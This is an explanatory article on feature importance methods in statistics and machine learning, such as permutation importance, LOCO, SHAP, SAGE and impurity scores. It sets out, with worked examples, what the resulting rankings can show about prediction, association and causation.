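# What Feature Importance Rankings Can Show: Prediction, Hypothesis Tests and Causes

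## Feature rankings and the conclusions drawn from them

Feature importance techniques in statistics and machine learning score the inputs of a predictive model by how much they contribute to the model's output or accuracy. Sorting the inputs by score gives a feature ranking. Researchers compute these rankings in medicine, genetics, ecology and the social sciences, usually to learn about more than the model. Suppose a clinician trains a model to predict kidney disease and finds that blood pressure ranks first. She would like to learn something about kidney disease from this. Whether she can depends on what she wants to conclude, how she computed the scores and what else she knows about her data.

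### An everyday case: bicycle rentals

A predictive model is a rule that takes known facts about a case and estimates an unknown one. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the records of a bicycle hire scheme. For each of 731 days, the records list the number of rentals and twelve facts such as temperature, humidity, wind speed, season and day of the week. The twelve facts are the features, and the number of rentals is the outcome.

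An algorithm called a learner uses records of days with known rentals to produce the model. In *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) distinguish the learner from the model, which is the specific function the learner produces. Given a different two years of records, the same learner would produce a somewhat different model.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how bad an estimate is. With squared error, the usual choice for quantities, an estimate of 4,000 rentals on a day with 4,300 has a loss of 300² = 90,000, and an error twice as large has four times the loss. The learner searches for a model with a low average loss on the training days, but a low average there is weak evidence that the model will predict other days well. Wright and colleagues give the extreme case of a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the features, that is split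 until every endpoint holds a single training case. Such a tree reproduces its training data perfectly but may fail on new data. Analysts therefore set some cases aside before training and measure the loss on these held-out data.

The model in the bicycle example is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. On held-out days, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 623 rentals, and the model accounted for 90% of the variance in rentals.

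An importance score gives each feature one number. One common method is to shuffle a feature's values among the held-out days, so that a January day may get a July temperature, and measure how much the error grows. If shuffling temperature raises the typical error from 623 to 1,400 rentals and shuffling wind speed raises it to 650, their scores are 777 and 27, so temperature ranks higher. Other methods measure other things. When Ewald and colleagues applied two of them to the bicycle data, both put temperature and season among the top six features, but in different orders. They also advise computing scores on held-out data, and cite an experiment in which features made of pure noise appeared important when analysts computed the scores on the training data.

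### Four conclusions of increasing reach

Suppose temperature comes first. An analyst might want the ranking to support any of four claims:

1. This fitted model uses temperature.
2. Models of this kind need temperature to predict rentals well.
3. Temperature is associated with rentals in the population, that is, across all the days the scheme might see and not only the 731 on record.
4. Changing the temperature would change the number of rentals.

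Establishing each claim takes more than checking the one before it. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the software package of that name, distinguishes three possible targets of an importance analysis, which correspond to claims 1 to 3.

The narrowest conclusions are about how one fixed model uses its inputs. An analyst can draw them from a single set of held-out cases, but they apply only to that model.

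When the target is the learning algorithm rather than a single model, the analyst refits the model many times on resampled data and estimates how much models trained by this algorithm on samples of this size depend on the feature. For example, season and month carry much the same information, so one forest may rely mostly on season and the next mostly on month. One forest can therefore use season even though forests in general don't need it.

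The broadest of the three targets is the data-generating process, the real-world process that produces the features and the outcome together. The object of study is the best possible prediction function, which under squared loss returns the average outcome for each combination of feature values, E[Y | X = x]. Because this function is unknown, analysts approximate it with a strong learner, often by searching across several classes of model or combining them. Burk and colleagues concede that in practice this looks very similar to an analysis of the learner, usually with more demanding model building.

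"Associated" in claim 3 also has two meanings, which Ewald and colleagues illustrate with a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. She may ask which biomarkers carry information about the disease on their own, which is a question about marginal association. Or she may ask whether she needs to measure a given biomarker once she has the others. That is a question about conditional association, which means that a feature carries information about the disease beyond what the other features carry.

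Claim 4 matches none of the three targets, because it concerns an intervention, while all three targets describe how features and outcomes occur together when nobody interferes. The claim means that if the same days had been warmer, more people would have cycled, which is clear even though a hire scheme can't change the weather. For features such as a price or a drug dose, a claim of this kind is usually the one people care about. Burk and colleagues state that importance does not imply a causal effect.

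### Breiman's two cultures

The idea that an accurate predictive model is a good source of scientific information owes much to the statistician Leo Breiman, who also introduced the shuffling score in his work on random forests. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described nature as a black box that turns inputs into responses. The analyst wants both to predict the responses and to learn how nature connects them to the inputs. He saw two cultures among analysts.

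Data modelers start by assuming a form for the process that produced the data, such as a linear equation plus random noise. They estimate its coefficients, check the fit with statistical tests and draw their conclusions from the coefficients. Algorithmic modelers treat the process as unknown. They look for any function that predicts well and judge it by its accuracy on data not used to fit it. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture and 2% to the algorithmic modeling culture.

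He had spent thirteen years as a consultant before returning to a university, and his consulting projects shaped his view. He worked on one for the US Environmental Protection Agency that aimed to detect chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra, with 25,000 compounds for training and 5,000 for testing. Standard statistical classifiers were hard to adapt to spectra of varying length. A decision tree that drew on 1,500 yes-or-no questions reached 95% accuracy.

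Breiman complained that the majority culture in statistics draws conclusions about the model's mechanism, not nature's. If the equation is a poor match for nature, those conclusions may be wrong even if the error bars are small. He described a study of sex discrimination in faculty salaries that fitted a linear equation to gender and 25 variables on academic performance. The gender coefficient passed the usual significance test, and people took this as strong evidence of discrimination, though almost nobody had checked whether a linear equation could have generated the salaries.

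Breiman argued that more accurate models give more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data. He illustrated this with records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, and 19 features. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard data model for a yes-or-no outcome, lowered that to 17.4%, and a random forest lowered it to 12.3%. The regression coefficients identified features 7 and 11 as important, while the forest's shuffling scores identified 12 and 17. Breiman trusted the forest's list because the forest predicted better. He then ran forests on feature 12 alone and on feature 17 alone. Each had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better, so he concluded that one feature of the pair supplied nearly all the predictive power. Most scientific uses of feature rankings rely on some version of his principle about accuracy,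 whether or not it is stated.

The journal printed comments from other statisticians alongside Breiman's paper. Brad Efron, who had analyzed the same hepatitis records, asked in what sense a feature such as 12 or 17 is "important" or "not important". David Cox pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. His example was how a 10% cut in the medical use of X-rays would affect annual cancer cases in the United States. That question concerns claim 4 on the ladder, and held-out cases from the same conditions as the training cases cannot settle it.

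### Describing, predicting and explaining

Nine years later, the statistician Galit Shmueli systematically examined the distinction behind Cox's remark in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), which sorts statistical work by its purpose. Descriptive modeling summarizes the structure of a data set compactly, predictive modeling aims to produce accurate estimates for new cases, and explanatory modeling tests causal hypotheses. The same equation can serve all three purposes. In the social sciences, she observes, explanatory work nearly always consists of fitting regressions to observational data, and the causal interpretation comes from the researchers' theory, not the regression.

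The features that belong in a model depend on its purpose. One of her examples is a study that set out to explain the final prices of 461 eBay coin auctions. The researchers left out the number of bidders, because bidders decide whether to join partly in response to the things being studied. But someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction would include the number of bidders so far.

There is also a purely statistical reason why the best predictive model need not be the true one. With squared loss, the error to expect on a new case splits into three parts:

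expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂)

Var(Y) is noise that no model can remove. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the models fitted to many samples. It appears when the model has the wrong form. Var(f̂) measures how much the fitted models differ from one sample to the next. A researcher testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, while a forecaster wants a small total error and will accept some bias if this reduces variance by more.

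Shmueli works this through for a linear equation with two features that both truly affect the outcome. Leaving out the second feature makes the equation false. For features measured in standard deviations, her condition for the false equation to predict better comes to

β² × n × (1 − r²) < σ²

where β is the true effect of the omitted feature, n the number of cases, r the correlation between the two features and σ² the variance of the noise. Take β = 2, r = 0.9 and σ² = 100. With 100 cases the left side is 4 × 100 × 0.19 = 76, which is below 100, so the false equation wins: for new cases with the same feature values as the old ones, its expected squared error is 101.76, against 102.00 for the true equation. With 200 cases the left side is 152 and the true equation wins, by 101.00 to 101.26. Omitting the feature always costs 0.76 in squared bias. Estimating its coefficient costs σ²/n, which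 is 1.00 with 100 cases and only 0.50 with 200. So a real effect can drop out of the best available predictive model simply because the data are too few or too noisy, or because another feature overlaps with it too much.

*Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) places importance scores, along with other methods for making models transparent, under description in this scheme. The model has picked up patterns from the data used to develop it, so a score for the model summarizes those patterns. The word "explainable" in the field's name is therefore slightly unfortunate, since it does not carry Shmueli's causal sense.

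### Null hypotheses and p-values

Statisticians usually test a claim by trying to reject a null hypothesis, a statement that there is no association or no effect, such as "this coin is fair". The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Nine heads in ten tosses has a p-value of about 0.02, because a fair coin gives nine or more of the same face in 22 of 1,024 equally likely sequences. The p-value is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A hypothesis test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05. A valid test at that threshold rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

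For feature importance the difficulty is that "no importance" can mean several things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, write out a separate null hypothesis for each, and theirs line up well with the ladder:

- For a fitted model: with the other features held fixed, the prediction stays the same whatever value this feature takes.
- For a class of models: the lowest error achievable without the feature equals the lowest error achievable with it. (They define this for the whole population, so unlike the learner target it does not depend on sample size.)
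- For the population: the feature and the outcome are independent, either outright or given all the other features.
- For a causal effect: the outcome has the same distribution whatever value someone sets the feature to.

Rejecting one of these hypotheses does not by itself reject another, so a test's p-value can be interpreted only if its null hypothesis is stated. This is also a fair answer to Efron's question about hepatitis.

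### Confounders, mediators, colliders and interventions

The causal claim needs some vocabulary of its own. Carriero and colleagues supply a compact set of examples, all built around kidney disease.

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome. Diabetes can cause kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin, so it is a confounder of insulin and kidney disease. A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. Smoking raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure damages the kidneys, so blood pressure is a mediator between smoking and kidney disease. A collider is a common effect of two variables. Old age and kidney disease both make a hospital stay more likely, so hospitalization is a collider. Looking only at hospital patients can change the apparent relation between age and kidney disease, or create one.

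An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The notation do(X = x) distinguishes setting a value from observing it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have diabetes, and that 160 of those 200, and nobody else, take insulin. Suppose also that 30% of people with diabetes and 5% of the others develop kidney disease, and that insulin has no effect on the kidneys. Of the 160 people who take insulin, 48 (30%) develop the disease, compared with 52 (about 6%) of the other 840, so taking insulin is an excellent predictor of kidney disease. Under do(insulin = yes), all 1,000 people take insulin, and 60 people with diabetes and 40 others develop the disease, which is 10% of the total. Under do(insulin = no), nobody takes it and the same 100 people develop the disease, so the rate is the same under both interventions even though the observed rates differ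 by a factor of nearly five.

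## How importance scores are computed

Most importance scores compare the loss when the model has a feature's information with the loss when it does not. The methods differ in how they remove the information, whether they then fit a new model, and which other features are present. A few scores instead measure changes in the predictions or a by-product of training.

A small example shows how far the scores can differ. Suppose that

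Y = X1 + X2 + 0.7·X3 + noise

where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and X3 is independent of both. X1 and X2 could be the temperatures at two neighboring weather stations. The model under study is the true equation, f(x) = x1 + x2 + 0.7·x3, and the loss is squared error. The model has no errors and the scores follow from algebra, so any disagreement between them comes from their definitions.

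### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the shuffling score from the bicycle example. Measured as the increase in average loss on held-out cases, it is

PFI_j = E[L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

L is the loss, X_−j means all features except feature j, and X̃_j is a value of feature j taken from a random case. A single shuffle may be unrepresentative, so analysts usually shuffle several times and average the results. The method takes little compute because it needs only new predictions from the existing model.

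In the example, shuffling X1 changes each prediction by X̃1 − X1. The two values are independent and each has variance 1, so the average squared change is 2, and the loss rises by 2. X2 also scores 2. For X3, the change is multiplied by 0.7, so the score is 0.49 × 2 = 0.98. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the score for any linear equation fitted by least squares as 2β²·Var(X_j), where β is the feature's coefficient. The formula does not include the correlation between the features.

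### Impossible cases

Shuffling X1 breaks its link with the outcome, as intended, but also its link with X2. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. After the analyst shuffles pregnancy status, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. With the two weather stations, if the temperatures are normally distributed, the gap between the stations exceeds 1.34 in only 0.3% of real cases, but in about 34% of cases after shuffling.

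A model still returns a prediction for such cases, but it is extrapolating, because no training data lay nearby. This does no harm when the model is the true equation, which is correct everywhere, but a learned model can be wrong where it has no data. Each tree in a random forest predicts the average outcome of the training cases that ended up at the same endpoint. No training cases have high x1 and low x2, so the endpoint that covers this region takes its average from cases where both are high or both are low. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on data in which only x1 affected the outcome and x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The predictions depended on x1 alone near the data but also on x2 in the empty regions, which raised x2's importance even though it had no effect on the outcome.

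Hooker and Mentch's main simulation had ten features with known coefficients and 2,000 cases, repeated 50 times. With independent features, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the features correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked that pair above three other features with the same coefficient of 1, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order. The distortion therefore appeared only when features were correlated and the learner was flexible, a combination they note is very common.

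The errors can be very large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features to a well-known set of 506 records on house values around Boston. The model explained about 92% of the variance on test data. Shuffling the feature for land zoning raised the average squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values was only 84. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72 and the feature no longer ranked first. A random forest on the same data was much less affected, which makes sense because a product of two features can become huge for an impossible pair of values, while a forest can only return averages of outcomes in its training data.

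### Conditional permutation importance

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, traced the favorable treatment of correlated features to two causes. Trees tend to select such features while they grow, and the unrestricted shuffle then gives these features a further advantage. They proposed a shuffle that respects the other features. The formula is the same as for permutation importance, except that the replacement value comes from the conditional distribution:

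X̃_j drawn from the distribution of X_j given X_−j

One simple way to do this is to group cases with similar values of X2 and shuffle X1 only within each group. Another is to predict X1 from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, and add them back to the predictions. In the example, the best linear prediction of X1 is 0.9·x2, and its error has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. When one station reads 2, the redrawn value for the other averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Redrawing either X1 or X2 this way raises the loss by 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. X3 keeps its score of 0.98 because it is unrelated to the other features.

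The analyst keeps the same outcome model but now also needs a model of the feature, which can be wrong. Borgonovo and colleagues show that shuffling prediction errors can still produce values outside the possible range. They therefore convert every feature to a normal scale, shuffle the errors there and convert back. They prove that this reproduces the original distribution if the converted features are jointly normal. On Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature problem, the method came close to the correct conditional scores for linear regression and neural networks, with more scatter for random forests. Burk and colleagues provide several ways of drawing the values in their software. They note that assuming joint normality is fast but works only for continuous features, while more flexible methods handle mixed data but take more computation.

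The analyst can also preserve the feature's relation to a chosen group of the other features and break its other relations, a method called relative feature importance. This is the same as ordinary permutation importance if the group is empty, and the same as conditional permutation importance if the group contains every other feature.

### LOCO, for single features and groups

LOCO, short for leave one covariate out, removes the feature from the data and trains again:

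LOCO_j = E[L(Y, f_−j(X_−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here f_−j is the model that the same learner produces without feature j. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines the estimated score as the average difference between the two models' losses on the test cases. Both models make predictions only for real cases, which avoids the problem of impossible ones. The method takes a lot of computing time because it needs one fit without each feature, plus one with all of them. Twelve features therefore require thirteen fits, and more if the learner has a random element and the analyst wants stable scores.

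Without X1, the best model gives X2 extra weight and becomes 1.9·x2 + 0.7·x3. It lacks only the part of X1 that X2 cannot predict, so the loss rises by 0.19, which is X1's score. X2 also scores 0.19, and X3 scores 0.49. These scores are exactly half the conditional permutation scores because the refitted model in effect uses the best guess of the missing value, while redrawing adds random error to that guess. For linear models, Hooker and Mentch prove that this factor of two holds approximately whenever the features are linearly related. In their simulations, conditional redrawing and three kinds of refitting ranked the features in the same order, up to random variation, for all three learners.

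*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that conditional permutation, although it has the same target as dropping the feature and refitting, can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated features. Whether 0.19 is an underestimate depends on what it is supposed to measure. It is exactly the accuracy lost if the first weather station closes. For a class of models that Raskutti and colleagues define, the null hypothesis is about this same quantity. But 0.19 is a poor measure of X1's weight in the equation, since X1 and X2 have larger coefficients than X3.

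Dropping features in groups helps with this. For a group S the formula becomes

LOCO_S = E[L(Y, f_−S(X_−S))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

If both X1 and X2 are removed, the model loses the whole variance of X1 + X2, which is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. That is twenty times what it loses when only one is removed. An analyst who saw only the two scores of 0.19 might discard both features and lose most of the predictive power. Hooker and Mentch point out that the single-feature scores do not show the joint score, and recommend removing pairs of features and refitting the model.

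The opposite procedure starts from a constant prediction and adds a single feature. With X1 alone, the best prediction is 1.9·x1, which explains a variance of 1.9² = 3.61. X2 alone also explains 3.61, and X3 alone explains 0.49. Burk and colleagues consider this procedure rarely useful for single features, because simpler methods can measure the association between two variables, but more useful for a group of features chosen from knowledge of the subject.

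### Shapley values: SHAP and SAGE

X1 adds 3.61 to the explained variance if it comes first and 0.19 if X2 is already there. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants, averages over all the possibilities. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and noting what each contributes when it enters. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution:

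φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S of the other features, p is the number of features, and |S| is the size of the subset. The factor in the first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature j. v(S) is the value that the features in S achieve together. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists the conditions that only this division satisfies. For example, the shares must add up to the total, features that always contribute equally must get equal shares, and a feature that never contributes must get nothing.

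The meaning of the result depends entirely on v. In SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, v(S) is the model's average prediction given what the features in S are for one particular case:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

SHAP gives each feature a share of the difference between the model's prediction for a case, when all features are known, and its overall average prediction, which is the starting point when none are known.

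For a case with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, the model predicts 1.7, compared with an average prediction of 0. X3 contributes 0.7 in any order. If X1 comes before X2, learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected prediction by 1.9, because a high reading at one station suggests a high reading at the other. Learning that x2 = 0 then lowers it by 0.9. If X2 comes first, learning its value changes nothing, and X1 then adds 1. Averaged over these two orders, the contributions are 1.45 for X1 and −0.45 for X2.

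Such conditional averages are hard to compute for real data, so Lundberg and Lee suggest assuming, as a simplification, that the features are independent. For a linear model, each feature's share is then its coefficient times its value minus its mean, which gives X1 a share of 1, X2 0 and X3 0.7. But filling in unknown features without regard to the known ones again creates impossible cases. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues found a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) for which the model predicted 6.0. Its property tax rate had a SHAP value of 448, and one of the predictions used to calculate that value was a price of about −1,000.

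Software commonly ranks features by their mean absolute SHAP value over many cases. In the three-feature example, these means are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.56 for normally distributed features under the independence assumption. The calculation doesn't use the true outcomes, so a SHAP ranking shows which features move the predictions, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

SAGE, the method that Covert and colleagues proposed, divides accuracy instead. Its v(S) is the reduction in loss compared with always giving the average prediction:

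v(S) = E[L(Y, f_∅)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))]

The restricted model f_S averages the original model's predictions over the features outside S, so SAGE doesn't require a refit. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that with squared loss and the best possible model, v(S) equals the variance that the features in S explain, Var(E[Y | X_S]). In the example, X1 contributes 3.61 when it comes before X2 and 0.19 when it comes after, so its SAGE value is (3.61 + 0.19)/2 = 1.90. X2 has the same value, and X3 has 0.49. The three values add up to 4.29, the total variance that the features explain.

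Replacing all the outcomes with random numbers that have mean 0 and no relation to the features would leave every SHAP value unchanged. But the SAGE values would then add up to −4.29, because the model would do worse than a constant prediction. The two methods are still closely related. Covert and colleagues show that applying SHAP's procedure to the loss instead of the prediction, then averaging each feature's share over all cases, gives the SAGE values.

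Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, and each additional feature doubles that number, so software samples random orders of the features. Covert and colleagues' practical algorithm also fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. They note that the scores then reflect more of how the model works and less of the information in each feature.

### Impurity importance in tree ensembles

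Random forest software often reports another score, impurity importance, which is based on how the trees grow and needs no held-out cases. At each node, the algorithm looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the outcomes. The Gini index is a common measure of how mixed a group is. For an outcome with two classes, it is G = 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of one class.

Suppose a node holds 100 patients, 50 of them ill, so that G = 0.5. A question about blood pressure splits them into 60 patients with 45 ill (G = 0.375) and 40 patients with 5 ill (G = 0.219). The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.219 = 0.3125, and blood pressure earns a credit of 0.5 − 0.3125 = 0.1875. As *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data* describes, the score adds up these credits over all nodes of all trees, weighting each node by its number of cases:

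Impurity importance_j = Σ over nodes t that split on feature j of n_t × (decrease in G at t)

Here n_t is the number of cases at node t. The calculation removes no feature and refits no model, which makes it very fast.

Impurity importance is also biased. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 cases with a two-class outcome and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none of the features was related to the outcome, the average impurity importance over 1,000 runs strongly favored the continuous feature and those with many categories. When the researchers made the two-category feature informative, so that the chance of one outcome class was 30% in one category and 70% in the other, impurity importance still failed to identify it.

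Strobl and colleagues identify two causes of inflated importance scores for features with many categories. The first is that the algorithm keeps the best split it finds, so a feature with more possible splits is more likely to have one that looks good by chance. A feature with two categories has one possible split, a feature with four has seven, and a feature with ten has 511. The second cause is that each tree trains on cases drawn with replacement. Some cases appear more than once and others not at all, which exaggerates chance associations, and more so for features with many categories.

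In the same simulations, permutation importance was free of the bias only on average, although *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data* describes it as free of the bias. Scores for uninformative features centered on zero but varied more from run to run when a feature had many categories, so a useless feature could rank first in a single analysis. With the 30% and 70% chances, the informative feature ranked first in 93% of runs of the standard software. With chances of 45% and 55%, it ranked first in only 19%, no better than picking one of the five at random. These figures rose to 99% and 37% with a forest that drew cases without replacement and chose features by a test that allows for the number of categories. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, later corrected the impurity score so that the number of categories no longer biases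 it, and kept almost all of its speed.

### One model, different leaders

The true equation from the start of this section contains no trees, so it has no impurity importance. The other methods rank its features as follows.

| Score | What happens to the feature | New outcome model? | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Shuffled across all cases | No | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
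| Conditional permutation importance | Redrawn to fit the other features | No | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| LOCO | Dropped from the data | Yes | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| SAGE | Averaged out, over all subsets | No | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.49 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | Averaged out, over all subsets | No | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

X1 and X2 rank highest under three of the methods and X3 ranks highest under two, even though the model is perfect and there is no estimation error. The sizes of the scores also can't be compared between rows. For X3, which is independent of the other features, permutation importance is twice LOCO only because of how the two are defined.

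The methods disagree because X1 and X2 are correlated. If their correlation is r, their permutation importance is always 2, their LOCO score is 1 − r² and their SAGE value is 1 + r. At r = 0, every method in the table ranks X1 and X2 ahead of X3. LOCO and conditional permutation importance rank X3 first once r exceeds about 0.71. The SAGE values of X1 and X2 instead rise with r, because each feature also carries information about the other's contribution.

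*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) argues against using permutation and impurity importance. It calls them heuristics that do not converge to a meaningful population quantity as the data grow, and uses LOCO, conditional permutation importance and SAGE instead. This criticism seems too sweeping for permutation importance. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, with squared loss and a perfect model, it has a definite target, which is the average squared change in the prediction when the feature takes a value drawn independently of the other features. But when features are correlated, this average includes combinations of feature values that never occur, and a learned model's predictions for those combinations depend on the learning algorithm, not on the data.

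### Two rankings of the bicycle data

Ewald and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in the bicycle data, where permutation importance and LOCO, both with squared loss, ordered the features differently. Both methods placed temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 in the top six.

Overlap between the features is a plausible explanation. Shuffling the temperatures makes the existing forest's predictions worse because it was trained to use them. If the analyst instead drops temperature and trains a new forest, the season and the month can replace much of the lost information. Ewald and colleagues also conclude that the top features under permutation importance tend to share information with others, and that some may not be associated with rentals at all. Whether that is possible depends on what each score implies about association.

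Hooker and Mentch had found a similar pattern in hourly records of bicycle rentals with 14 features. They compared the standard permutation score of a random forest with a version that shuffles a feature and then trains a new forest on the shuffled data. Many features ranked similarly under both, but temperature looked important under the standard score and quite unimportant after retraining. An analyst who used the standard score to choose features might have kept temperature and left out the year, possibly making later analysis worse.

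## What a zero or nonzero score implies about association

Ewald and colleagues warned that some features with high permutation importance in the bicycle data may have no association with rentals. Whether that can happen depends on what a score of zero means, which differs between methods. Raskutti and colleagues write a separate null hypothesis, or null, for each meaning of "no importance". They ask which null a method is meant to address, and whether its score is zero exactly when that null is true. For many scores, this last condition holds in only one direction. With some scores, for example, a nonzero value means the null is false, but a zero value doesn't mean it is true.

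These rules apply to population scores, the values an analyst would get from unlimited data. An estimate from a real sample is almost never exactly zero, so applying the rules to estimates also requires a statistical test.

### Four nulls

Leaving causes aside, Raskutti and colleagues' nulls for a feature X_j have these exact forms:

- Functional: f(x) = g(x_−j) for every x, where f is the prediction function and g is some function of the other features.
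- Marginal: I(X_j; Y) = 0.
- Conditional: I(X_j; Y | X_−j) = 0.
- Risk-based: R*_−j − R* = 0.

I is the mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. R* and R*_−j are the lowest average losses that a chosen class of models can reach with and without the feature. The risk-based null therefore depends on the class of models and the loss, while the marginal and conditional nulls depend on neither. The functional null does not involve the data, so a feature can satisfy it in one model and violate it in another that predicts equally well.

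A feature can satisfy the marginal null but violate the conditional one. Suppose a corridor light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Someone sets each switch by tossing a fair coin. Learning the position of one switch leaves the chance that the light is on at 50%, so each switch satisfies the marginal null. But once the position of one switch is known, the position of the other determines whether the light is on, so each switch is associated with the light conditional on the other.

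A feature can also have a marginal association with the outcome but no conditional one, which is the more familiar case. For example, if the outcome depends only on X1, and X2 is a noisy copy of X1, then X2 is associated with the outcome but adds nothing once X1 is known. Since either null can hold without the other, a score that is zero exactly when the marginal null is true cannot also be zero exactly when the conditional null is true, except in settings where the two nulls coincide.

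### When the nulls coincide

Analysts often compute a score suited to one null hypothesis and draw a conclusion about another. Raskutti and colleagues prove several results on when this is valid.

If a feature X_j is independent of all the other features, the conditional null implies the marginal null. Under the conditional null, the outcome's distribution depends only on the other features. Their distribution is the same whatever value X_j takes, so the outcome's distribution is too. A marginal association therefore guarantees a conditional one for such a feature. The reverse fails in the light switch example, where the two switches are independent and each has a conditional association with the light but no marginal one.

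The functional and conditional nulls coincide if the outcome is an exact, smooth function of the features and X_j can still vary over a continuous range once the others are known. Under the conditional null, the function can't change as X_j varies, because X_j would then give information about the outcome beyond what the other features give. Few real outcomes are free of noise, but *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) uses a version that allows additive noise that is independent of the features. The function is then the true regression function, m(x) = E[Y | X = x], not the analyst's fitted model.

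The equivalence fails when features are exactly redundant. Let X2 = X1 and Y = X1. The models x2 and ½x1 + ½x2 both predict Y perfectly. The first does not use X1, while the second does, but X1 satisfies the conditional null in either case because X2 carries the same information. X2 also satisfies it by symmetry, even though dropping both features would remove all information about Y.

The risk-based and conditional nulls coincide only if the loss scores the whole predicted distribution and is lowest only for the true one. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, has this property. The loss is 0.22 if the model gave that outcome a probability of 80%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. The class of models must also contain the true distribution and be able to express it without the feature when the feature is unnecessary.

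A model class that is too narrow can make a redundant feature look essential. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' examples, X1 is uniform between −1 and 1, and X2 and Y both equal X1². Once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about Y. But if the analyst allows only linear equations, the best equation with X2 has no error. Without X2, no straight line in X1 fits the parabola better than a constant, so the mean squared error rises to the variance of Y, 4/45 or about 0.09. LOCO with linear regression would therefore assign all the explained variance to X2, even though X2 is conditionally null.

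### Rules for interpreting a score

Ewald and colleagues worked out what an analyst can conclude from a zero or nonzero score for each method. In the table, an optimal model has the lowest possible average loss. Under squared loss, it predicts only the average outcome for given features, while under cross-entropy it predicts the outcome's whole distribution.

| Score | Association in question | A nonzero score establishes it if | A zero score rules it out if |
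|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Marginal | The feature is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome | The same holds, the feature is also independent of the others overall, and the model is optimal for cross-entropy |
| Gain from one feature over a constant prediction | Marginal | The models are optimal for squared loss or cross-entropy | The models are optimal for cross-entropy |
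| Conditional permutation importance | Conditional on all other features | No further assumption | The model is optimal for cross-entropy |
| LOCO | Conditional on all other features | Both models are optimal for squared loss or cross-entropy | Both models are optimal for cross-entropy |
| Relative feature importance | Conditional on a chosen group | The feature is independent of those outside the group, given the group and the outcome | The same holds, also given the group alone, and the model is optimal for cross-entropy |
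| SAGE, with missing features drawn to fit the known ones | Conditional on at least one subset of the others, possibly the empty one | The model is optimal for squared loss or cross-entropy | The model is optimal for cross-entropy |

The proofs for nonzero scores all start by supposing that the association is absent, then show that removing the feature changes nothing. For conditional permutation importance, if the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, then a value redrawn to fit the other features is statistically indistinguishable from the real one. The model's average loss must then stay the same, however good the model is, so a nonzero score shows that the association exists. This is the only score in the table for which a nonzero value shows an association without any assumption about the model or the features, though the redrawn values must come from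 the correct distribution.

If a feature adds no information, the best possible predictions with and without it are identical, so their losses are equal and the LOCO score is zero. Imperfect models can have different losses even then. For example, a learner that overfits a useless feature can predict worse with it than without it, which gives a negative score where there is no association.

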